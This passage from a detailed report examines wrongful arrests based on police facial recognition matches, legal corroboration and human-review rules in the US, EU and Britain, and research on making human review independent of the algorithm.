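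The impersonation case fits the usual definition of automation bias least well, because the officer was right to accept the match. She would probably have made the same mistake if a colleague had recognised the man in the photographs. *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026) reports that she relied on artificial intelligence instead of investigating fully, but did not act dishonestly. Prosecutors have not put her on their list of officers whose credibility is in doubt. Their spokesman said officers generally go on it for dishonesty or an arrest, "not for mistakes".

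The difference between dishonesty and error also matters in Dillon's case. The ACLU alleges that the investigator knowingly or recklessly kept favourable evidence from the judge. Automation bias is a good explanation if he left out the plate-camera results because the match made them seem unimportant, but not if he hid them because he knew they weakened his case. The documents alone are consistent with either motive.

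A fairer test would compare how investigators treat names from software with how they treat names from people, such as anonymous callers or shopkeepers. Volunteers in the Maryland experiment followed a human's label about as much as a computer's, and in Williams's case the police got the name from a bank employee who had used the software. The software itself makes a difference if detectives check anonymous tips more thoroughly than search results. If they check both equally badly, removing the software would end its supply of convincing lookalikes but wouldn't fix the poor checking.

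## Do legal verification requirements work?

Legislators, courts and police forces have tried to make officers check facial recognition results properly. Their rules require up to three things: a person must review the result before police act on it, a second person must confirm the review, and police must have evidence against the suspect that does not come from the search.

Reviewing and confirming a match both involve looking at faces, so they protect a candidate who plainly differs from the person in the probe image but do much less for a close lookalike. Corroboration requires independent evidence, such as a timesheet that puts the candidate at work in another state, which can clear him even if he looks just like the offender.

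| Source of the error | Review by one person | Confirmation by a second person | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate looks noticeably different from the person in the probe | Should catch it | Should catch it if the first reviewer was careless | Can catch it |
| The candidate is a close lookalike | Often misses it | May make the same mistake | Can catch it |
| The face is right, but somebody else used the photograph | Cannot catch it | Cannot catch it | Can catch it, for example with account records |
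| The face is right, but the person was only a bystander | Cannot catch it | Cannot catch it | Can catch it only if it concerns the crime itself |

Evidence can be independent of a facial recognition search and still be too weak to protect an innocent person. Suppose one in ten people in a database lives in the city where the crime took place, and an investigator checks a list of 50 innocent candidates for a local. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9^50, or more than 99 per cent. If the investigator instead looks for someone whose phone was near the crime scene at the time, which is true of one innocent person in 1,000, the chance is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5 per cent. Either fact could satisfy a rule that requires only "additional evidence".

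### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

In 2018 a security camera recorded a thief taking watches from a Detroit shop. A Michigan State Police examiner ran a facial recognition search on a still from the footage and chose Robert Williams from the list of candidates. Detroit police then showed a photo line-up that included Williams to a security contractor, who had watched the footage but had not seen the theft in person. She picked Williams, and in January 2020 officers arrested him at his home.

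According to the ACLU's complaint on Williams's behalf, the picture was grainy and badly lit, and the thief was not looking at the camera. Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, told the city's police board that the detective had done "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The lawsuit also alleged, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application, and that the city had no policy on facial recognition and no training on its dangers.

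Detroit first responded by adding reviewers. The police department told Michigan Public, in *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), that after Williams's arrest it had created a facial recognition policy with three independent sign-offs. But in February 2023 officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. Police had run video from a petrol station through facial recognition software and put an old photograph of her in a line-up, and the victim picked her. If the sign-offs were in force by then, they did not prevent her arrest. That would not be surprising, because three reviewers can correctly agree that two women look alike even when they are different people.

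Williams settled his lawsuit in June 2024. Detroit paid him $300,000, according to the Associated Press report *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024). The city also accepted rules summarised in the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*. Detroit police may not arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition result, or on a result plus a photo line-up that directly followed it. They also may not hold a line-up based on a facial recognition lead unless they have independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime.

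The restriction on line-ups is the most original of these rules. A ban on arrests alone would still let police show the photograph to a witness, and a witness who has studied a lookalike's face may remember it in place of the offender's. Police cannot undo that later, even if they find better evidence. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls such a line-up "rigged" and says that every wrongful arrest involving the technology in Detroit resulted from one.

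The rule will probably let some robbers escape. When the only evidence is a clear picture and a victim who saw the robber well, Detroit police can no longer run the picture through facial recognition and then show the victim the match in a line-up. But a line-up that follows a search is weaker evidence than it seems, and police can still use the candidate's name to look for phone records, purchases or stolen goods, and hold the line-up once they find such evidence.

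The *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) also requires examiners to tell detectives, courts and lawyers about anything that made a search less reliable, such as a poor image. Examiners and investigators must complete forms for every search, which makes it harder for a warning to get lost between offices, as may have happened in Robert Dillon's case in Florida. The department must train investigators who use the technology.

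The agreement gave the department 180 days to audit past cases in which a facial recognition lead preceded an arrest or an arrest warrant. The audit goes back to February 2017, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case summary by Acker and O'Hara (2023) that O'Hara updated after the settlement. If the only evidence was a lead, or a lead and a line-up, the department must tell the prosecutor, who can then tell the defence. This could help people who pleaded guilty without knowing how police had found them. The audit would also show how many arrests were based on no other evidence, which can't be worked out from lists of known wrongful arrests.

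A federal court can enforce the settlement for four years. According to an ACLU summary (2024), Detroit may not weaken the protections during that time and must notify the ACLU of Michigan before changing the policies. This gives the rules more force than an ordinary police manual, but they bind only Detroit, and the court's supervision ends in 2028.

### What the US Constitution requires

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires probable cause for an arrest, whatever a department's policy says. Woodruff also sued, and her case shows that this standard may give little protection once a witness has chosen a photograph. In August 2025 Judge Judith Levy called her arrest "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed her claim against the officer who had prepared the warrant. Levy held that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, and that the officer had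 not immediately known of anything that ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice. *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (White, Associated Press) reported that her lawyer planned to appeal. The settlement would have barred Detroit police from holding Woodruff's line-up without other evidence against her.

A Kentucky detective, by contrast, had no witness who had picked out his suspect. On 30 August 2024, a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash a cheque at a bank in Florence. The teller thought his Texas driving licence was fake and refused, and he left. The bank's cameras had a clear view of his face.

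The fullest account of what followed is *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, from the Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still through facial recognition software, which linked it to a mugshot and to a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer concluded, for reasons that are not on record, that the profile belonged to Alain Vizcay Osorio, the man in the mugshot. Judging by the images in the case, Osorio and the suspect were both Black men with facial hair, but their head shapes, features and complexions differed.

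Kilmer wrote in his sworn complaint that he had found the mugshot using "investigative tools", compared it with the video and seen that the two men matched. A court issued a warrant. Police arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky, where he stayed in jail until he posted bail on 24 January. He lived in Nebraska, and prosecutors dropped the case in May after he showed that he had been at work there when the man presented the cheque.

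The Florence police had a lead-only policy, which let officers use a facial recognition result as guidance but not to establish probable cause without further investigation. Osorio alleges in his lawsuit that Kilmer ignored the policy. He is suing for false arrest and malicious prosecution, which here means causing someone's continued detention without probable cause.

Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to end the case in November 2026. He ruled that the Fourth Amendment forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

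A warrant normally protects the officer who obtained it from a claim of false arrest, unless the officer knowingly or recklessly misled the judge and the rest of the application would not have supplied probable cause. Meredith found that only the mention of "investigative tools" and the claim that the photographs matched connected Osorio with the bank. The rest of Kilmer's complaint described the crime. The department had warned Kilmer in its policy that he could not rely on the software alone. According to Osorio, he did so anyway and did not tell the judge who issued the warrant.

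Kilmer cited *Snyder v. United States*, in which a federal appeals court held that failing to verify information does not by itself make an arrest unlawful. Meredith replied that the information in *Snyder* came from an FBI file and that nobody in that case had accused the officer of misleading a judge.

Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. He argued that Osorio could not point to an earlier case holding that it was unconstitutional to rely on facial recognition alone. Meredith did not require one. If courts always did, the first people harmed by any new technology could never win. He relied instead on two more general precedents. *Rieves v. Town of Smyrna* bars officers from finding probable cause in unreliable evidence, and *Tlapanco v. Elges* protects people from arrests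 that officers obtain with recklessly false statements.

He added that the violation would have been obvious even without those precedents. He imagined a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, about each passer-by and then applies for a warrant based on its answer. The comparison is unfair to facial recognition as a source of leads, because a search, unlike the toy, provides real information. Meredith acknowledged that the software is probably more reliable, but he objected to trusting either one without question.

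The case is at an early stage. Meredith had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing. The detective could still obtain immunity if evidence shows, for example, that he compared the photographs carefully or had other reasons to suspect Osorio. The judge gave him 14 days to answer the amended complaint and scheduled a hearing for 19 November to reconsider the timetable.

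Even if Osorio wins, the ruling would have limited effect. An officer who told the judge that a facial recognition match was his only evidence, and got a warrant anyway, would have a stronger defence than Kilmer because he would not have misled anyone. A district court's decision also does not bind other courts. Finally, the ruling would concern a match without corroboration, so police elsewhere could try to avoid it by showing a photograph to a witness, as police did in Woodruff's case.

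Fan (2025) argues that lawyers have relied too heavily on the Fourth Amendment in this field, and that rules of evidence would deal better with inaccurate and secretive searches. She would require corroboration before facial recognition and similar searches of large databases could be the basis for an arrest or a conviction. The two lawsuits give her argument some support, because both plaintiffs had to sue after their arrests and challenge an individual officer's conduct. Under a fixed requirement, every officer would know in advance what an application needs.

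### State laws

Maryland's verification requirement took effect in October 2024. A facial recognition result may not be the sole basis for probable cause or a positive identification, and police need additional evidence that they obtained independently. The law also limits searches to listed crimes, most of them serious, restricts which databases police may use, and requires prosecutors to tell defendants about a search.

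The most important words in Maryland's statute are "independently obtained". A timesheet or a fingerprint from the scene clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a photo line-up held after a facial recognition search does. If Maryland's courts accepted such a line-up as independent, the statute would allow an arrest like Woodruff's. Detroit's settlement explicitly addresses line-ups, so it is stricter on this point, although it covers far fewer people.

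Washington State's 2020 facial recognition law requires "meaningful human review" when an agency uses the technology to make decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The reviewer must be trained to assess the result and have the authority to change the decision. The law also bars police from using a result as the sole basis for probable cause. Requiring that authority is sensible, because a reviewer who can only pass on the software's answer can't correct its mistakes. But a trained reviewer with the authority to change a decision can still mistake one face for another.

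ID Tech reports that a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. If enacted, the bill would go further than the state's court rulings on what prosecutors must disclose.

### The European Union and Britain

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, places the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including most that identify people remotely by their faces. It divides responsibility between the provider, usually the company that develops a system, and the deployer, such as the police force that uses it.

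Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can do so effectively and "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, write that this appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt the duty will achieve much. The Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness, yet the bias arises among the deployer's staff. Psychologists trace it to motivation and organisation as well as design, and a provider can add a warning to the screen but cannot reduce a reviewer's caseload. Article 26 does require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training.

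Experiments at the University of Kent also give reason to doubt that verification requirements work, because wrong labels still misled students who had been warned that some were wrong.

Laux and Ruschemeier add that regulators would struggle to prove that automation bias had occurred, because for many decisions nobody knows what the unbiased answer would have been. This is less of a problem with faces than with decisions such as job applications, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and a force can test its reviewers on pairs whose answer it already knows.

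Article 14 also bars deployers from acting on an identification from one of these systems unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. But this rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A government could therefore exempt its police, who are among the people most likely to arrest someone because of a wrong identification.

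Where the rule applies, an agency can satisfy it with little effort. The Act's preamble allows one of the two people to be the system's operator and suggests that an automatic log of their separate checks may be enough. It does not require the second person to be unaware of the first one's conclusion.

Under Article 26, police must obtain authorisation from a judge or a similar authority to search retrospectively for a particular suspect, but not to make an initial identification of a potential suspect from verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. Many searches with a picture from a crime scene will probably fall under that exception. But the Act forbids police to take any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person "based solely" on the output of such a search. This ban has no exception for disproportionate burdens.

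How much the ban protects people depends on the word "solely". If an officer looks at the candidate's photograph, agrees with the software and makes an arrest, a police force could argue that the decision rested on the officer's judgement as well as the output. The ban would then require little more than a human review. A stricter reading would require evidence other than the facial match. The stricter reading is closer to the purpose of the rule, since the officer is judging a resemblance that the software selected, but the text does not settle which reading is correct.

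These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the rules for this category of high-risk system to 2 December 2027. A similar ban for live scanning, in Article 5, has applied since February 2025.

Britain has no statute specifically for police facial recognition, though the Home Office began consulting on a legal framework in December 2025. The government plans to require independent tests for bias, which would strengthen the duty that South Wales Police breached in the *Bridges* case. These tests would not by themselves stop an officer from arresting the wrong person, because even unbiased software returns lookalikes.

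### Whether police follow the rules

Police broke corroboration rules long before Meredith's ruling. *Arrested by AI*, a January 2025 Washington Post investigation by Douglas MacMillan, David Ovalle and Aaron Schaffer, examined documents from 23 American police departments that had detailed records of their facial recognition searches. In 15 of the departments, across 12 states, officers had arrested people after the software identified them, with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of these arrests broke the department's own policy.

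The figure of 15 in 23 counts departments that made at least one arrest after a search without corroboration, so it does not measure the share of arrests that lacked it. A department that runs thousands of searches also has more chances to break a rule than one that runs ten. The 23 departments were not a random sample. Departments with detailed records may be more careful than others, which would make the national picture worse. The investigation still shows that written policies often fail to control what officers do, and the allegations against the Florence detective fit this pattern.

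Reno, Nevada, had no policy on facial recognition. In September 2023 the system at the Peppermill casino flagged Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on the premises. Killinger showed police several identity documents, including a driving licence with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. The officer, Richard Jager, suspected that someone at the state's motor vehicle department had helped Killinger get a false licence. Jager's sergeant told him to make the arrest so that fingerprints could establish Killinger's identity, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

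Fingerprints are the kind of independent evidence a corroboration rule requires, but police arrested Killinger first to get them. They already had independent evidence that contradicted the match. Officers can overlook such evidence under a rule that requires only support for the match. They also need to consider evidence against it, and to tell the judge about that evidence if they apply for a warrant.

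According to Killinger's amended complaint, Jager testified in January 2026 that an arrest based on facial recognition required corroboration and that there had been none. Jager could evidently state the rule by then, and Killinger's lawyers argue that the city should have taught it to him earlier. Their claim that Reno officers made thousands of unlawful arrests this way remains an allegation.

Human review eventually caught the error. A city prosecutor could not confirm that Killinger was the banned man and passed the case to a detective, Monique Sheahan. She watched body-camera footage of the man the casino had banned and saw that he and Killinger were different people. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that court records show she was ordered not to write up her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful. Making the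 same comparison before the arrest could have prevented it, and a written report might have warned other officers.

Reno police needed the warning, since they had considered the casino's system "so reliable" that they asked the casino to help identify suspects with it, according to city lawyers' filings. Yet a former security guard at the casino declared under oath that up to half of the alerts during his shifts were false, while its security director put the figure at around 10 per cent. Neither figure is a proper measurement, but even at the director's lower one, an officer who arrested on every alert would be wrong about one time in ten.

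### When human review is a formality

A more basic objection is that requiring human review can make matters worse. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Lawmakers approve flawed systems because they believe reviewers will correct the errors, and officials can blame the reviewers when errors get through.

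South Wales Police, the Home Office and the Pinellas sheriff's office have all responded to criticism of their systems by pointing to the human users. Kilmer's sworn complaint also described a human review, stating that he had compared the photographs. The judge who issued the warrant could not tell from that sentence whether Kilmer had spent an hour or a few seconds on the comparison.

In the Reno case, the ACLU and the Innocence Project, a group that works to free wrongly convicted people, told the court that human review adds another risk of error. This is true if a reviewer can choose a different candidate or turn a weak lead into a confident identification. But a reviewer who can only reject candidates cannot add to the false matches the software produced. Officers in London's early live trials rejected many alerts, and Sheahan saw the difference between two men when she compared them.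 Abolishing review because it often fails would leave more innocent people on the candidate list. The objection is more persuasive as an argument against treating review as a sufficient safeguard.

Green's criticism largely does not apply to corroboration, because corroboration does not depend on the reviewer's visual judgement. A payment record will show whose card the offender used even if the reviewer is tired, untrained or too impressed by a score of 93. A supervisor, judge or defence lawyer can also check the record later, which they cannot do with a reviewer's impression.

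Police can also turn corroboration into a formality. They may count a line-up, a shared home city or a previous conviction as independent evidence, although many innocent people on a long candidate list would fit. They may also stop looking once they have found one supporting fact. A stronger rule would specify which evidence does not count, as Detroit's does for line-ups, and require police to include in the warrant application any facts that point away from the suspect.

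Such a rule works best if someone outside the investigation applies it before the arrest. A judge reviewing a warrant application can ask what connects the suspect to the crime besides his face, and can assess the answer without being skilled at comparing photographs. The judge in Osorio's case could hardly have known to ask, because the application called the software "investigative tools".

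## How can human review be made more independent of the machine?

A corroboration rule protects people after a reviewer has made a mistake. Police can also try to reduce mistakes, most obviously by adding a second reviewer, but this helps less if both reviewers make the same mistakes.

Suppose software produces 100 false matches, and each of two reviewers catches 60 per cent of those she sees. The first lets 40 through. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the second misses 40 per cent of those 40, and

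100 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 16

pass both. If the second always follows the first, all 40 pass and the extra review achieves nothing.

The number of false matches that pass both reviewers is probably closer to 40 than the first calculation suggests, partly because both reviewers face the same lookalikes. Suppose half of the 100 false matches are easy and each reviewer catches 90 per cent of those, while the other half are hard and each catches only 30 per cent. Each reviewer still catches 60 per cent overall. But even if neither knows what the other decided, an average of 25 false matches pass both reviewers, of which 0.5 are easy and 24.5 are hard.

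A second reviewer who can see the first one's decision may also defer to it, as volunteers did when they saw another person's label. If seeing "match" halves the second reviewer's chance of catching each error, about 33 of the 100 errors get past both reviewers. Police can hide the first decision, but the lookalikes will be just as hard to tell apart.

### Judging the faces before seeing the machine's answer

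The simplest change is to make the reviewer record an answer before she sees the software's score. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, suggest that she could then revise her answer, as long as she documents the change.

In the time-pressure experiment by Hua and colleagues, people judged the faces before seeing the machine's answer, but they still switched from a correct answer to the machine's wrong one 138 times. The experiment had no group that saw the machine's answer from the start, so it can't show whether judging first reduced deference.

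A written first answer still helps a supervisor. Participants switched to the machine's answer in about one in six of their 10,062 judgements, and these included every harmful switch. A police force could send a case to another reviewer whenever somebody changed "different" to "same" after seeing a score. This would not catch a reviewer who was wrong from the start, and anyone looking at a candidate list already knows that the software rated the faces as similar.

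### Hiding scores, rank and case details

Fingerprint examiners also search databases and receive ranked lists of candidates. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2012 experiment by Itiel Dror and colleagues, who shuffled such lists before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and identified it as a match more often, whether or not it was the right one.

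Stewart and Kukucka tested whether scores and case details affected how 149 Americans recruited online compared faces. Each participant compared a probe image from a real criminal investigation with three candidates, all presumably innocent, and could choose one or none. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, they told participants that one candidate had committed similar crimes, one had been in prison at the time of the crime, and one had served in the Coast Guard, again assigning these details at random.

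| Information shown with the candidate | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of wrong identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Similar past crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Coast Guard service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

In this experiment, a high score made a face look more like the offender's but did not make people choose it more often. A criminal record made the face look more like the offender's and also made people choose it more often. The experiment therefore gives better evidence for hiding case details from reviewers than for hiding scores. However, the two tasks used different faces, white men in one and Black men in the other, so the difference between scores and case details may have another cause. Most participants also did badly on an attention check. The offender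 was never among the candidates, so the experiment could not measure how many true matches reviewers would miss without the scores or case details.

The reviewer should see only the images, and the investigator should combine the reviewer's conclusion with the rest of the evidence. An investigator needs to know if a suspect was in prison during a robbery, because he then did not commit it. But his imprisonment has no bearing on whether two photographs show the same face. If his record influences the reviewer's comparison and the investigator then cites the same record as support, the record counts twice.

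*Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes a police service where fingerprint examiners analyse the mark from the crime scene before they see the reference print. Otherwise they tend to work backwards from the clearer print and find details in the mark that aren't there. A face reviewer could also list the scars and moles visible in a blurred probe image before opening the candidates' photographs. The police service already hid names, but was only considering whether to hide scores and shuffle candidates.

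### A second reviewer who does not know the first answer

Stewart and Kukucka recommend that a qualified colleague verify every facial identification without knowing the first reviewer's conclusion, as experts advise in other forensic fields. The World Economic Forum procedure that IDEMIA reproduces includes such a check. Part of the case for it comes from an early fingerprint study, in which examiners changed 17 per cent of their own earlier judgements of the same prints after researchers told them that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. A colleague who learns the first reviewer's conclusion before comparing the faces risks being swayed in a similar way.

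To conceal the first reviewer's answer from the second, a unit would have to send rejected candidates for a second opinion along with accepted ones. If it sends only accepted candidates, every second reviewer soon learns that someone has already said yes, even with no name on the form. The EU's two-person rule does not require units to conceal the first answer or mix in rejected candidates.

### Known innocents and known answers

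A witness who picks a filler from a police line-up has clearly made a mistake. Candidate lists have no fillers, and Stewart and Kukucka repeat a description of them as "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer". They propose adding similar-looking people who were dead when the crime took place, so that some choices would be clearly wrong.

Fillers would also let a force estimate its error rate. Suppose each list contains five candidates from the search and five dead people who look equally like the offender. A reviewer who makes a mistake is then as likely to choose a dead person as a living innocent one. If reviewers pick a dead person in 10 of 200 searches, they have probably also picked about 10 living innocent people without anyone noticing.

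Adding fillers works only if they are as convincing as the candidates. *The impact of fillers on lineup performance* gives an example from computer simulations of witness line-ups in which adding more fillers made no difference when the innocent suspect closely resembled the culprit and the fillers did not. To find equally good lookalikes, police would probably have to run the same search on a similarly large collection of people who could not have committed the crime. Using fillers this way is only a proposal for facial recognition, borrowed from other forensic work. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* examines the method with mock fingerprint examiners.

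Test cases with known answers are already used to assess face identification. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) reports on an international test for forensic laboratories taken by 16 examiners, 19 laboratories and 37 "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. People taking such a test know they are being tested and may be unusually careful. Slipping test cases into ordinary work would give more realistic results and provide feedback that reviewers rarely get, since police seldom learn that a rejected candidate was the right person.

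A short test can identify a very poor reviewer, but it can't show that a reviewer is good. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, someone who catches all 20 false matches in a test could still be missing up to 14 per cent of such cases. If they catch all 100 in a longer test, that upper limit falls to 3 per cent.

### How facial examiners compare faces

Forensic facial examiners learn to compare faces feature by feature, a method known as morphological comparison, rather than trust their overall impression. An examiner might look first at the rim and lobe of each ear, then at the nose, the mouth, and any scars or moles. For each difference, she considers whether lighting, camera angle, expression or age could explain it, or whether the photographs must show different people. She then gives a graded conclusion, such as that the observations "support to some extent" that the photographs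 show the same person.

The best test of forensic face examiners' accuracy is by Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*. They sent 20 very difficult pairs of faces to 57 examiners, who had three months and could use their normal tools. They also tested 30 facial reviewers, who make quicker comparisons to produce leads, along with super-recognisers, fingerprint examiners and students. Everyone rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person).

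The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a participant gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen pair of images of the same person than to a randomly chosen pair of different people, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The median was 0.93 for examiners, 0.87 for reviewers, 0.83 for super-recognisers, 0.76 for fingerprint examiners and 0.68 for students. Examiners gave the highest "same person" rating to under 1 per cent of the pairs showing different people. But being an examiner does not guarantee accuracy, since at least one did worse than the median student.

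Super-recognisers can match examiners' accuracy but work differently. Towler, Dunn and colleagues found that super-recognisers were fast, confident and inclined to answer "same person", whereas examiners were slow and favoured neither answer. The examiners' habits are safer in a police search. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) adds that examiners agree with each other more than super-recognisers do. This makes their work more consistent, but a second examiner with the same training may repeat the first one's mistakes.

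Stewart and Kukucka, summing up the research on training, call its benefits small and inconsistent, so sending police reviewers on a course may not help much. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed 11 professional courses, all of which taught feature comparison, and tested four of them on 152 novices and 236 practitioners. Nobody had previously checked whether these courses improved accuracy.

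Narrower instruction looks more promising. *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training* describes a 14-slide course that teaches people to compare ears and facial marks, and reports better results on masked faces. The training may help less with police images, because distant cameras often don't capture moles or ear shape.

Many police users have had no training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government audit which found that only 5 per cent of FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training. Training might at least teach users what a score means, but testing would be a better way for a force to find people who are good at comparing faces.

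### Averaging judgements instead of checking them

In all the procedures so far, the reviewer checks the machine's work. Phillips, Yates and colleagues instead tried a method called fusion, in which a person and an algorithm judge the same pair of faces separately. The result is a simple average of their ratings.

The algorithm's scores first have to fit the human scale. If its lowest score in the test is 0.2 and its highest is 0.8, a score of 0.7 becomes

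(0.7 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) × 6 − 3 = +2.

An examiner who rates the pair −3 brings the average down to −0.5, while a less confident examiner who rates it −1 brings it to +0.5. The average therefore reflects the examiner's confidence, and the examiner's rating and the machine's are produced independently.

The best of the four algorithms in the 2018 study scored 0.96 alone. Combined with a single examiner, it reached a median of 1.0, better than two examiners combined. An older algorithm that performed at the level of the students brought no improvement. Two reviewers often lack independence from each other, but Phillips and colleagues infer that people and machines have different weaknesses, so their errors partly cancel out.

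Fusion also handles errors differently from a rule requiring both reviewers to accept a match. If the two reviewers in the earlier example, each with a sensitivity of 2, make independent errors, averaging their impressions raises the sensitivity to 2 × √2, or about 2.83.

| Rule | True matches accepted | False matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 84% | 16% |
| Both reviewers must accept | 71% | 2.5% |
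| Average of both, same criterion | 92% | 8% |
| Average of both, stricter criterion | 81% | 2.5% |

Requiring both reviewers to accept a match eliminates most false matches but loses many true ones. Averaging their confidence ratings and applying a stricter criterion keeps ten more true matches in every 100 without accepting more false ones, because it uses how sure each reviewer was as well as what she decided.

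The 2018 results may not carry over to police searches. The photographs were frontal views from a good camera, and the combination may still make mistakes despite its median of 1.0 on 20 pairs. The researchers also chose pairs that were difficult for people and older algorithms. In a police search, the algorithm itself chooses the candidates, so they all have high scores relative to the rest of the database, and averaging those scores in again would push every result towards "same person". A second algorithm with different weaknesses might help, but two programs trained on similar data may confuse the same faces.

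An average can also hide a decisive observation. If an examiner sees a permanent scar on one face and clear skin on the other, the candidate should come off the list however high his score. A sensible system would let a documented difference like this override the average.

### When a human partner helps

Combining a person's judgment with an algorithm's does not always improve on the algorithm alone. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed two tests to find out when it does. In one, 73 people judged 84 pairs of faces for 30 seconds each. The other was the 20-pair test from 2018, which 184 people took.

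Averaging a person's judgment with the machine's improved accuracy when the two were about equally accurate, and reduced it when the gap was large. The researchers call this the proximal accuracy rule. People somewhat less accurate than the machine could still improve its results, as the table of AUC values shows.

| | 84-pair test | 20-pair test |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Best cut-off for the gap between person and machine | 0.092 | 0.188 |
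| Least accurate person worth including | 0.855 | 0.770 |
| Mean with everyone combined with the machine | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Mean with only suitable people combined | 0.969 | 0.975 |

On the 84-pair test, 18 of the 73 combinations did worse than the machine alone. On the 20-pair test, combining everybody with the machine lowered the mean below the machine's score, although the median was higher. A force that averaged the software's scores with the ratings of whichever officer was free could therefore get worse results than the software alone.

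The researchers chose each cut-off using the same data they then used to measure the improvement, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. One cut-off was also twice the other, so a force can't simply adopt 0.092 as a standard. It would have to test its own reviewers and software on photographs with known answers.

The rule in *Unlocking the power of partnership* discards the judgement of anyone outside the useful range and uses the machine's result instead. That may be the most accurate choice on a test, but it would break any law that requires a human to review the match. Police could instead assign the case to a better reviewer.

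### Replacing scores with likelihood ratios

Averaging gives a better ranking of pairs, but a combined rating of +1.5 is no easier for an investigator to interpret than a vendor's score of 93. Forensic scientists prefer a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a finding is under two explanations:

likelihood ratio = probability of this score if the photographs show the same person / probability of this score if they show different people.

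A ratio of 1 means the score is worthless as evidence. As an example with invented figures, suppose a laboratory has tested a program on many pairs and looks up how often scores fall between 85 and 86.

| Images | Mated pairs in this range | Non-mated pairs in this range | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear portraits | 8 in 100 | 2 in 10 million | 400,000 |
| Blurred stills | 2 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 2,000 |

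The same score is 200 times stronger as evidence when the images are clear than when they are blurred. To get the odds that the candidate is the offender, the investigator multiplies the ratio by the odds before the search, as in the earlier line-up calculation. If the offender is equally likely to be any of 10 million people in a database, those prior odds are about 1 to 10 million. Leaving aside the other candidates' scores, even the ratio of 400,000 for clear portraits then gives only a 4 per cent chance that this candidate is the offender. If separate evidence has already narrowed the field to 1,000 people, the chance rises to 99.8 per cent with clear portraits and 67 per cent with blurred stills.

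The reliability of a likelihood ratio depends on the data used to calculate it. According to *3D Face Reconstruction* (2023), converting a score into a likelihood ratio requires a substantial amount of data representative of the case's image quality and demographic group. If strangers in the suspect's group reach a given score ten times as often as strangers in general, a reported ratio of 400,000 calculated from strangers in general should be 40,000.

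A program can also rank pairs perfectly while exaggerating every ratio, and the AUC would not reveal it. Forensic scientists therefore use a penalty called the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over mated pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over non-mated pairs].

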